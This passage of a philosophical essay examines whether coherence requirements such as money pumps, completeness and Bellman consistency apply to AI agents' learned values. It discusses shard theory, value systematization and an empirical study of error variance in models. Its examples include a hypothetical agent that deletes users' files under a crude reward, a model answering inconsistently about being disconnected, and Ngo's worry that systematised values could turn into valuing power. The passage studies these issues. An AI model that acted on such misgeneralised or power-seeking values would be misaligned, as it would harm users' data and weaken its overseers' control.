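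The argument depends on the principle of caution, which is open to doubt. Refusing every offer never requires the agent to act against its preferences, so an agent that knows it will refuse them has nothing to be cautious about. Gustafsson defends the principle with the simpler two-trade pump. Making both trades is irrational, he says, but the second trade on its own is not, so the first must be. Whether the first trade is irrational cannot depend on what the agent does afterward. Giving up indexed archiving for leaving was therefore a mistake even for an agent that was certain not to make the second trade. That conclusion is hard to accept, which counts against the premise that only the options ahead can make a choice irrational.

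Depending on the past has drawbacks. The agent has to remember what it turned down, so a coding agent that loses its record of earlier steps also loses its protection. Predicting the agent's choice requires knowing its history as well as its preferences and current options. But Bratman's norm of stability also gives past decisions some weight in present ones, and few people think that makes planning irrational. Gustafsson would answer that Bratman's reasons do not apply to his cases, where the outcomes already include everything the agent cares about and nobody else is relying on its plan. This disagreement is about what a perfectly rational agent could do. It gives little reason to expect that a capable agent will have complete preferences, since an agent that follows the policy avoids the loss whether or not it could rationally have dropped the policy.

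Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, though his argument against cyclic preferences doesn't. Most of his case for expected utility therefore doesn't apply to an agent that is allowed incomplete preferences. For continuity, he claims only something close to a money pump.

### An argument without trades

Some arguments about completeness involve no trades, so they do not depend on how an agent should treat its past. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent scores outcomes separately for disk space and for the user's control over her files, and prefers one outcome to another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one.

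| Option | Space | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the files | 10 | 0 |
| Leave the files | 0 | 10 |
| Archive the files | 4 | 4 |

The agent prefers none of the three to any other. The usual way to extend such preferences to gambles is to average each score separately. A coin toss between deleting and leaving averages 5 for space and 5 for control, so the agent prefers the toss to archiving. Yet whichever way the coin lands, the agent ends up with an option it does not prefer to archiving.

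*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) generalises the problem. Its negative dominance principle holds that one gamble can be preferable to another only if some possible outcome of the first is preferable to some possible outcome of the second. The paper proves that this principle conflicts with the independence axiom when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. It recommends allowing incomplete preferences and giving up independence.

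In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears use a version of the same principle to argue against gaps instead. They add the principle that a gamble is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones, and show that, with some modest further assumptions, the two principles rule out many kinds of gap. Their conclusion is about what is good for people and what is morally better, so it applies to an agent's preferences only if the agent is trying to track those things. For other agents, the coin toss shows that an agent with gaps must give up either independence or a principle that seems equally obvious, even when nobody offers it a trade.

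### Whether there is reason to be coherent

Even a successful money-pump argument would not settle how much authority the requirements have. Gustafsson does not claim that agents are likely to meet the programs he describes. He thinks that whether an agent is rational cannot depend on luck, so preferences that would force it to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. Someone who runs an agent on a server where nobody offers trades may accept this and still ask what is wrong with the agent's preferences there.

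Philosophers have discussed this question mostly in connection with beliefs and intentions. In *Reasons and Rationality*, Jonathan Way asks whether we always have reason to be consistent and to intend the means we believe necessary to our ends, as we plausibly have reason to meet moral requirements. John Broome treats these as requirements of rationality and gives many of them wide scope, which means that they govern a combination of attitudes without favouring any one of them. An agent that intends to wipe a disk and believes that it must disable the backup first can comply either by intending to disable the backup or by giving up the intention to wipe the disk. According to Daoust (2020), Broome was convinced in his 2013 book that such requirements are normative, meaning that they bear on what we ought to do, but could not find a satisfactory argument for this.

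Niko Kolodny argued in 2005 that there is no reason to obey coherence requirements as such. One of his arguments concerns requirements without wide scope, which he thinks exist. If intending to wipe the disk required the agent to disable the backup, and the agent had a reason to obey that requirement, it could give itself a reason to disable the backup just by forming a bad intention. He also finds it unclear what a reason to be coherent would consist in. If the agent believes both that a file is the user's and that it isn't, the evidence about who owns the file is a reason to drop one belief, and the inconsistency doesn't seem to add another.

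Kolodny still has to explain why incoherence feels like a mistake, and he attributes the pressure to be coherent to the reasons people believe they have. If an agent believes it has conclusive reason to archive the files, it will seem to the agent that it has reason to archive them, and Kolodny thinks this is enough to explain the pressure. Jason Bridges argues in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* that this explanation fails. A review of Benjamin Kiesewetter's *The Normativity of Rationality* agrees with Kolodny that nobody has a good answer to why we should always comply with coherence requirements. But it also reports Kiesewetter's objection to simply accepting this, that it is unclear what a requirement is if we need have no reason to obey it. *Are There Reasons to Be Rational?* takes the opposite view, arguing that anyone who treats reasons as basic, rather than derived from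 facts about rationality, should count reasons to be rational among them.

In *Fitting Things Together* (2021), Alex Worsnip defends coherence as a kind of rationality distinct from responding well to reasons. His defence starts from the view that, roughly, attitudes are incoherent when, by their nature, anyone who holds them together tends to give one up on becoming fully aware of the combination. People can hold contradictory beliefs, but usually by not thinking about both at once. Worsnip thinks we have reason to rule out incoherent combinations when we deliberate, whichever attitude we then give up.

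This account fits contradictory judgements better than it fits gaps in preference. If an agent notices that it has judged archiving the files both required and forbidden, it regards no option as permitted and cannot use its judgements to determine what it should do until it revises one of them. An agent that notices it cannot compare archiving the files with leaving them as they are can still rule out deleting them, choose either of the other options and carry out its choice. It may be fully aware of the gap without being inclined to close it.

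## Whether coherence requirements apply to learned values

An agent that exactly maximises a written utility function has coherent preferences by construction. Its preferences cannot form a cycle, because the function ranks outcomes by the numbers it assigns them. A trained agent has no such guarantee. Training adjusts its weights until the agent does well on a range of tasks, but need not include any check that it treats one user's thesis consistently with another user's database.

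Coherence requirements might still apply to an agent that learned its values in training. An agent may need some coherence to have values at all, or rationality may require coherence of every agent, wherever its values came from. If either is true, the requirements apply as soon as training ends. Training might also remove incoherence, or agents might remove it themselves when they reflect on what they value. These are predictions about how agents tend to develop, so they could fail for a particular agent.

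### How much coherence it takes to have preferences

Interpretationists hold that an agent has no desires if its behaviour is too chaotic for any desires to make sense of it. Bernard Williams made a similar point about belief, which Queloz (2025) applies to language models in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* Someone whose opinions keep changing for internal reasons has, in Williams's phrase, "something like propositional moods" instead of beliefs. Likewise, if the disk-cleaning agent archived a thesis one minute and deleted an identical one the next, though its instructions hadn't changed, we would hardly say it had a preference about theses.

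This argument requires much less coherence than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do. We can easily understand a person whose preferences among three holidays form a cycle but who prefers all three to a week in prison. We can also understand someone whose preferences have gaps, such as a person who can't decide between two jobs. The preferences of the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested rarely formed cycles, so these models are far from the point at which it stops making sense to attribute preferences to them.

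The argument also gives no agent a reason to become more coherent. An agent below the threshold has no preferences to criticise, and the argument doesn't address whether an agent that already has preferences should make them more coherent.

Local coherence is probably enough to attribute values to an agent. An agent might prefer archiving to deleting on users' laptops and deleting to archiving on test machines. Its choices are orderly in each setting, so we can say what it prefers in each, just as we can describe someone who is frugal at home and extravagant on holiday. Incoherence across descriptions of the same act is more damaging. If the agent refuses a command called "delete" but runs one called "clean up", knowing that both destroy the same file, its choices are still orderly under each name, but the best interpretation is that it avoids a word rather than that it cares about people's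 work. An agent with the concept WRONG therefore needs to be fairly coherent across different descriptions of what it recognises as the same act, though people sometimes fall short of this too.

An agent could meet the threshold for having beliefs but not for having values. *Are language models rational?* (2024) focuses on whether coherence norms apply to language models' beliefs, but notes that intentions and desires can also be assessed for rationality. An intention can be irrational given what else the agent believes and wants. A model with stable opinions about who owns which file, but no stable pattern in what it does with the files, would be subject to norms on belief but have no preferences for the other norms to govern.

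### Values that the agent did not choose

A company's training process gave the agent its preferences, but people do not choose their first values either, since they would need values to choose by. If unchosen values were exempt from coherence requirements, and so could not be irrational, human values would be exempt too. *Shard Theory*, an overview of a research programme that explains learned values by the history of reinforcement, describes how a baby might acquire one. The baby happens to get a lollipop onto his tongue, the sugar triggers innate reward circuitry, and his brain strengthens whatever computations were active just before. The details may be wrong, but some such process, along with upbringing, gives adults most of what they care about.

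The content of coherence requirements also suggests that they apply regardless of where an agent's values came from. An agent that judges archiving both required and forbidden cannot follow both judgements, whether it got them from its parents, a reward model or its own reflection. Kolodny's doubts about whether there is any reason to be coherent apply equally to people and machines.

People can revise their values, but an agent with fixed weights cannot change its standing preferences. If nobody can be required to do the impossible, the agent is not required to remove a cycle from those preferences. It may still be able to revise a judgement within a task. For example, if it writes in its notes that archiving is required and then that company policy forbids it, it can compare the two judgements, drop one and act on the other. So a coherence requirement on judgements can apply to the agent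 even if one on standing preferences cannot.

Developers decide whether to change the agent's standing preferences, and their reasons are mostly not about coherence. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) makes this point about anyone with power over an agent. Such people want the agent's preferences to match their own, and it is unclear that coherence gives them any further motive. A developer who finds that the agent protects theses only on some machines has a good reason to retrain it, but the reason is to protect the other theses rather than to make the agent coherent.

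Coherence can even be a sign of bad training. *Value Capture* examines what happens when people adopt an institution's metrics as their own values. These values are a problem both because they come from outside and because they leave out whatever is subtle or changeable, since metrics have to be stable and easy to apply at scale. In return, people get values that are clear, coherent and shared. A reward used in training also has to work at scale, and a crude one can produce a very coherent agent. A fixed penalty for every file missing from "Documents" might teach an agent to always protect that folder and always ignore the thesis in the downloads folder.

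### Where training removes inconsistencies

The best case for expecting some coherence comes from how certain training methods work. John Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* compares an agent's values to a cache, a store of results that a program keeps to avoid recomputing them. In a cache of Fibonacci numbers, each entry after the first two should be the sum of the two before it, so if three neighbouring entries are 3, 5 and 11, we know there is an error without looking at the rest of the list. Wentworth calls a cache coherent when all such local checks succeed.

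A value function similarly stores an entry for each state. Wentworth illustrates this with a game in which a player has ten turns to change a whole number between 0 and 99, and only the final number earns points. On each turn the player may add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5, or halve it if it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. From 23 the player can reach 25, 22 or 70, or stay at 23 by attempting to double it. The value of holding 23 on turn 5 must equal the highest turn 6 value among those four numbers. If the same rule holds for every number and turn, and the values on the last turn match the points, then a player who always moves to the highest-valued number gets the best final score available, so consistency between successive turns is enough for planning over the whole game.

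The general form of the check is the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over actions of [r + γV(s′)],

where r is the reward for the action and s′ is the state it leads to. For example, ignore discounting, so that γ is 1, and take a state in which only one action is possible. The action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state that the agent values at 3. The starting state should have a value of 1 + 3 = 4. If the agent values it at 5, its values disagree by 1.

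Q-learning corrects errors of this kind. After the 5 changes to a 4, the value of the previous state may be wrong too, and Q-learning will correct it the next time the agent passes through that state. So consistency spreads backwards along the routes the agent keeps taking.

Coherence spreads much less reliably to states that the agent never reaches in training. In a neural network, correcting one estimate also changes the estimates for similar states, sometimes for the better, but no step of training compares the values of two unreached states. An agent trained on laptops may have consistent values for compressing, moving and deleting files there. When it first works with a hospital's tape archive, it may value erasing a tape at 5 although it values everything that could follow at 3 or less. Training does the least to make values coherent in unfamiliar situations, which are often where we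 most need to know what an agent will do.

The Bellman check also depends on what we count as reward. In the example, the values 5 and 3 become consistent if the reward for the step is 2 instead of 1. A reply in the comments on Wentworth's post shows how to calculate single-step rewards that make any value function consistent. Wentworth therefore confines his claim to agents that care only about final outcomes. An agent whose values fail the checks in that setting does not maximise any utility function over final outcomes.

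This makes the test informative, but it doesn't cover many normative standards. One commenter gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually and to act with honour at every step. Similarly, an agent that refuses to delete files without permission may fail a test that checks only the final state of the disk, even though the agent isn't confused.

Many language-model agents act without consulting any stored value function, but Wentworth extends the idea of coherence to policies. In his example, a system always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. No values fit these choices if the system always chooses the highest-valued state and breaks ties at random. If it merely never chooses a lower value over a higher one, the three foods must have the same value, and with enough such cycles everything must. Wentworth leaves out chance and approximation,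 but he expects a weaker form of his arguments to hold for agents that are only roughly coherent, and trained agents would need that weaker form.

Training pushes language models towards consistency mainly within a single answer. Queloz points out that human raters mark down an answer that contradicts itself or what they take to be true. This does little to make a model's answer consistent with one it gave a different user the day before. He compares current models with newspapers as the satirist Karl Kraus described them, printed without regard for whether today's edition contradicted yesterday's. Researchers are exploring ways to train directly for consistency. But a model can learn to avoid contradictions in its answers without relying on consistency to work out what is true, let alone what to do.

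AI Impacts concludes that there is "non-zero pressure" on advanced AI to become more coherent, but that for all we know the pressure is often too weak to matter. Unless somebody intervenes, an incoherent agent will correct itself only if something like four conditions hold: it can detect the incoherence, it faces a realistic risk of serious loss, it regards that loss as a reason to change, and it can alter its own preferences. The disk-cleaning agent with cyclic preferences may meet none of them. It never compares its three preferences side by side, and no program is offering it trades. If one were, the agent might conclude that losing credits was fine, since it approved of every exchange. Its weights are also fixed, so it may be unable to alter its preferences.

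An agent that became more coherent would probably still be recognisable. AI Impacts describes a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. Under pressure to become more coherent, it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a passion for riding dolphins. It would then waste less and pursue its aims more effectively, which is desirable only if those aims were acceptable to begin with.

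### Errors that vary from run to run

One might expect more capable models to fail more consistently, if capability brings coherence. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of the results around their average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

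In a pass-or-fail test, for example, a run scores 1 if the user's file survives and 0 if it does not. If the file survives in proportion p of runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p).

| File survives | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 runs in 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 15 runs in 30 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 27 runs in 30 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

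On a single test of this kind, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. The agent that destroys the file every time scores 0%, and the safest of the three scores 90%. A high score means an agent's failures are inconsistent, not that they are common.

Hägele and colleagues tested three proprietary models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, 500 programming problems, and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so to separate length from difficulty, the experimenters split the answers to each question at their median length. The longer answers had markedly higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

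Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though the second trend was noisy and did not appear in Llama 3 models on the general-knowledge test. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

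Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers to a question cut the variance in proportion to the number of answers, but averaging can't correct an irreversible action that an agent has already taken, such as wiping a disk.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they think their tasks involved no real gap between what training rewarded and what designers wanted, and they worry that bias would dominate where such a gap exists. The agent that protects only "Documents" is such a case, because it would delete the thesis in the downloads folder on every run.

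Variance in performance is also not the same as incoherence in values. An agent may want the thesis archived on all 30 runs and lose it on three because it mistyped a path. Another may vary its choice between archiving the thesis and leaving it because it is indifferent between them, which is not incoherent. Conversely, an agent with cyclic preferences may act on them so consistently that its choices have no variance, and a money pump would work on it every time. These results are therefore compatible with the earlier finding that larger models have fewer cycles in their preferences.

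The safety questions bear more directly on values, and the models' answers also varied more when they reasoned for longer. In one example, which the experimenters chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected on almost every attempt. It may have had conflicting values, or it may have been indifferent or had no view.

The study also reports an older survey that dealt directly with goals. Six people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions by how well a single fixed utility function explained each one's behaviour, and five others ranked them by intelligence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. This result is suggestive, but it is based on the impressions of only 11 people.

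### Agents that simplify their own values

An agent might also become more coherent by working out what its values have in common. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a process in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Physicists did the same with beliefs when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's main example in ethics is utilitarianism, whose supporters start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare. The process balances simplicity against keeping the values one already has, which Ngo calls conservatism.

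For instance, training might leave the coding agent with three separate habits: it protects users' files, asks before sending email in their name, and does not read their private messages. It could systematise these into respect for people's control over their own affairs, or equally well into avoiding anything people would complain about. Each principle covers all three habits, but they lead to different conduct when nobody would find out. Ngo worries that an agent that values curiosity and access to more tools might come to value gaining power over the world.

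Ngo suggests several ways this could happen. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and it may favour simple values too. If developers reward agents for describing their intentions before they act, training may favour intentions that are easy to describe and justify. An agent might also reason its way to a broader value, and later training could build that conclusion into its weights. Ngo also mentions an opposite process, in which an agent that values resources in general, but trains only where money is the resource, ends up valuing only money. He accepts that all this is speculative. He also thinks AI systems may systematise less than people do, and people rarely feel the need to systematise their taste in food.

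A critic in the comments objected that the account presupposes a drive to systematise. If an agent values three things for their own sake, discovering a simple principle behind them gives it no reason to value the principle instead. It might use the principle as a shortcut, but it would keep checking that the shortcut still served the original three. To replace them, it would need a desire to systematise strong enough to override its other values, and it is unclear why training would produce one. Our evidence that minds systematise their values comes mostly from people who do moral philosophy on purpose, so it is weak evidence about what a training algorithm does.

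Ngo replied that unsystematic values are often poorly defined. Someone with two conflicting rules has no procedure for deciding between them, and may not know what counts as lying. A highly capable mind would plausibly notice that part of its thinking did not make sense and correct it. The critic answered that people with conflicting rules do choose, so they must weigh the rules somehow. Another commenter pointed out that they can add exceptions for situations where one rule should override the other, much as experienced chess players refine their principles.

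The objection is largely right. Ngo's reply gives an agent a reason to settle the conflicts it meets, but the agent can do that just as well by making an exception as by adopting a general principle. A preference for simplicity has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from training or from a habit the agent picks up. One commenter cites Jonathan Haidt's finding that, even in the West, educated people are the most inclined to demand justifications and to base all of morality on harm. Language models learn from a lot of text written by such people.

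### Values tied to contexts

According to shard theory, by contrast, training produces many shards, which are parts of a network that influence behaviour when certain inputs activate them. Training strengthens whatever was active when reward arrived, so each shard is tied to the circumstances in which it led to reward. In the disk-cleaning agent, one shard might steer the agent towards protecting files when a user's name is attached to them, and another towards freeing space when a disk is nearly full.

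The overview models the larger shards of such an agent as if they were negotiating over a common policy, which has to give each shard what it favours in its own contexts. If the negotiation were perfect, the agent would act much as if it were maximising a single blended utility function. The policy's implications outside all those contexts remain open.

The theory can also explain choices that are puzzling if a person has one fixed utility function. For example, someone might turn down a prestigious law school because she fears it would make her more selfish. Her other motives outweigh the selfish one now and steer her away from a place that would strengthen it. But according to the overview, the theory does not explain why people get better with age at learning from old mistakes, and the attempt will probably not succeed.

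*Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a post by DragonGod, argues that deep learning is unlikely to produce a strongly coherent agent, meaning one whose decisions are well described as maximising the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod also argues that no known animal is strongly coherent. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, yet they ended up valuing play and friendship for their own sake. DragonGod describes the argument as low-confidence speculation.

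Critics replied that a Go program reliably tries to win and does not get distracted. They also argued that someone could deliberately build a strongly coherent agent by putting a capable network inside a loop that scores plans and picks the best, and that agents with messier values could build one too. DragonGod answered that this shows only that such agents are possible, and asked one critic whether they would take a pill that turned them into a maximiser of a simple utility function.

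Another commenter took a position between the two. On this view, the shards in a developing agent come to interfere less with one another, and the agent resolves open conflicts among the things it cares about most. It does not become a global maximiser, because that would mean changing itself in ways its present values oppose. Of the three views, this is the most plausible for agents that nobody designs to be maximisers. If one shard leads the agent to move a thesis off a full server and another leads it to move the thesis back, the agent defeats both aims, so it has a reason to resolve the conflict. It has no similar reason to fix an exchange rate between theses and everything else it might affect.

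Context-bound values need not be inconsistent, because two shards that are never active in the same situation cannot conflict. They can conflict when their contexts overlap, as when a thesis is stored on a shared server that is running out of space. If training never included such a case, the agent's behaviour may depend on accidents of how its network generalises.

### Conflicts that are not mistakes

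The arguments from training and reflection imply that conflict among an agent's values should be removed. Queloz gives a reason to doubt this. He starts with the hope that language models can correct their training data because truths fit together. Anyone who knows that New York is east of San Francisco can work out that San Francisco is west of New York, and a false claim will eventually conflict with true ones. He calls a body of truths systematic if it contains no contradictions and its members support one another in this way.

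Queloz argues that truths about values are largely unsystematic, drawing on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values. Pluralists say that some of these values are incompatible, as truthfulness and kindness can be, and that people often have no common scale for weighing them. Following Ruth Chang, Queloz points out that we can often still compare values by judging which matters more in the situation, so not every choice between them is arbitrary. Pluralism therefore does not by itself imply that an agent's preferences must have gaps.

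If two of an agent's beliefs about who owns a file conflict, at least one is false. But two conflicting thoughts about what it ought to do may both be correct. For example, the agent may think it ought to archive the file because the user asked, and ought not to because the company promised to keep her data on the disk. Dropping either thought would mean ignoring something that matters. Utilitarians disagree because they think the agent has only one obligation here, and so do Kantians who hold that duties cannot conflict.

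This need not contradict the requirement that an agent not judge the same act both required and forbidden. Each of the agent's two thoughts is about what it ought to do given one consideration, so they work like reasons, which can conflict without contradicting each other. The agent still has to decide what to do, and a verdict that archiving is both required and forbidden would not help it decide. Even if Queloz is right, it is still reasonable to require an agent's final verdicts to be consistent. It is harder to defend requiring the agent to derive all its verdicts from a few principles.

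Queloz also argues that a model can fill gaps in its training by inference when truths support one another, but has less basis for inference when they do not. This is a problem for any agent that has to extend its values to situations it never met in training. Queloz may overstate the problem, since much moral knowledge does carry over from case to case. For example, an agent that knows it is wrong to destroy a thesis without permission can infer, without separate training, that the same is true of a novel.

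In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Queloz replies to Muriel Leuenberger, who used his point that practical deliberation is personal to argue against personalised AI moral advisers. According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the exchange also dealt with "spurious systematicity", an appearance of order that corrective techniques impose on a model, hiding the underlying problem. For example, an agent trained to give one tidy answer about the user's files might stop mentioning the company's promise.

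How systematic an agent needs to be may therefore depend on its task. In a companion paper, Queloz (2025) identifies five rationales for making thought systematic and argues that they should determine when, and how far, AI models need to be systematic. An agent that manages a hospital's backups should treat similar records alike, because the staff have to predict what it will do. But suppose a user asks the same agent whether to delete a dead friend's letters, as the friend wished, or keep them for his children. The agent may help her more by setting out the conflict than by resolving it.
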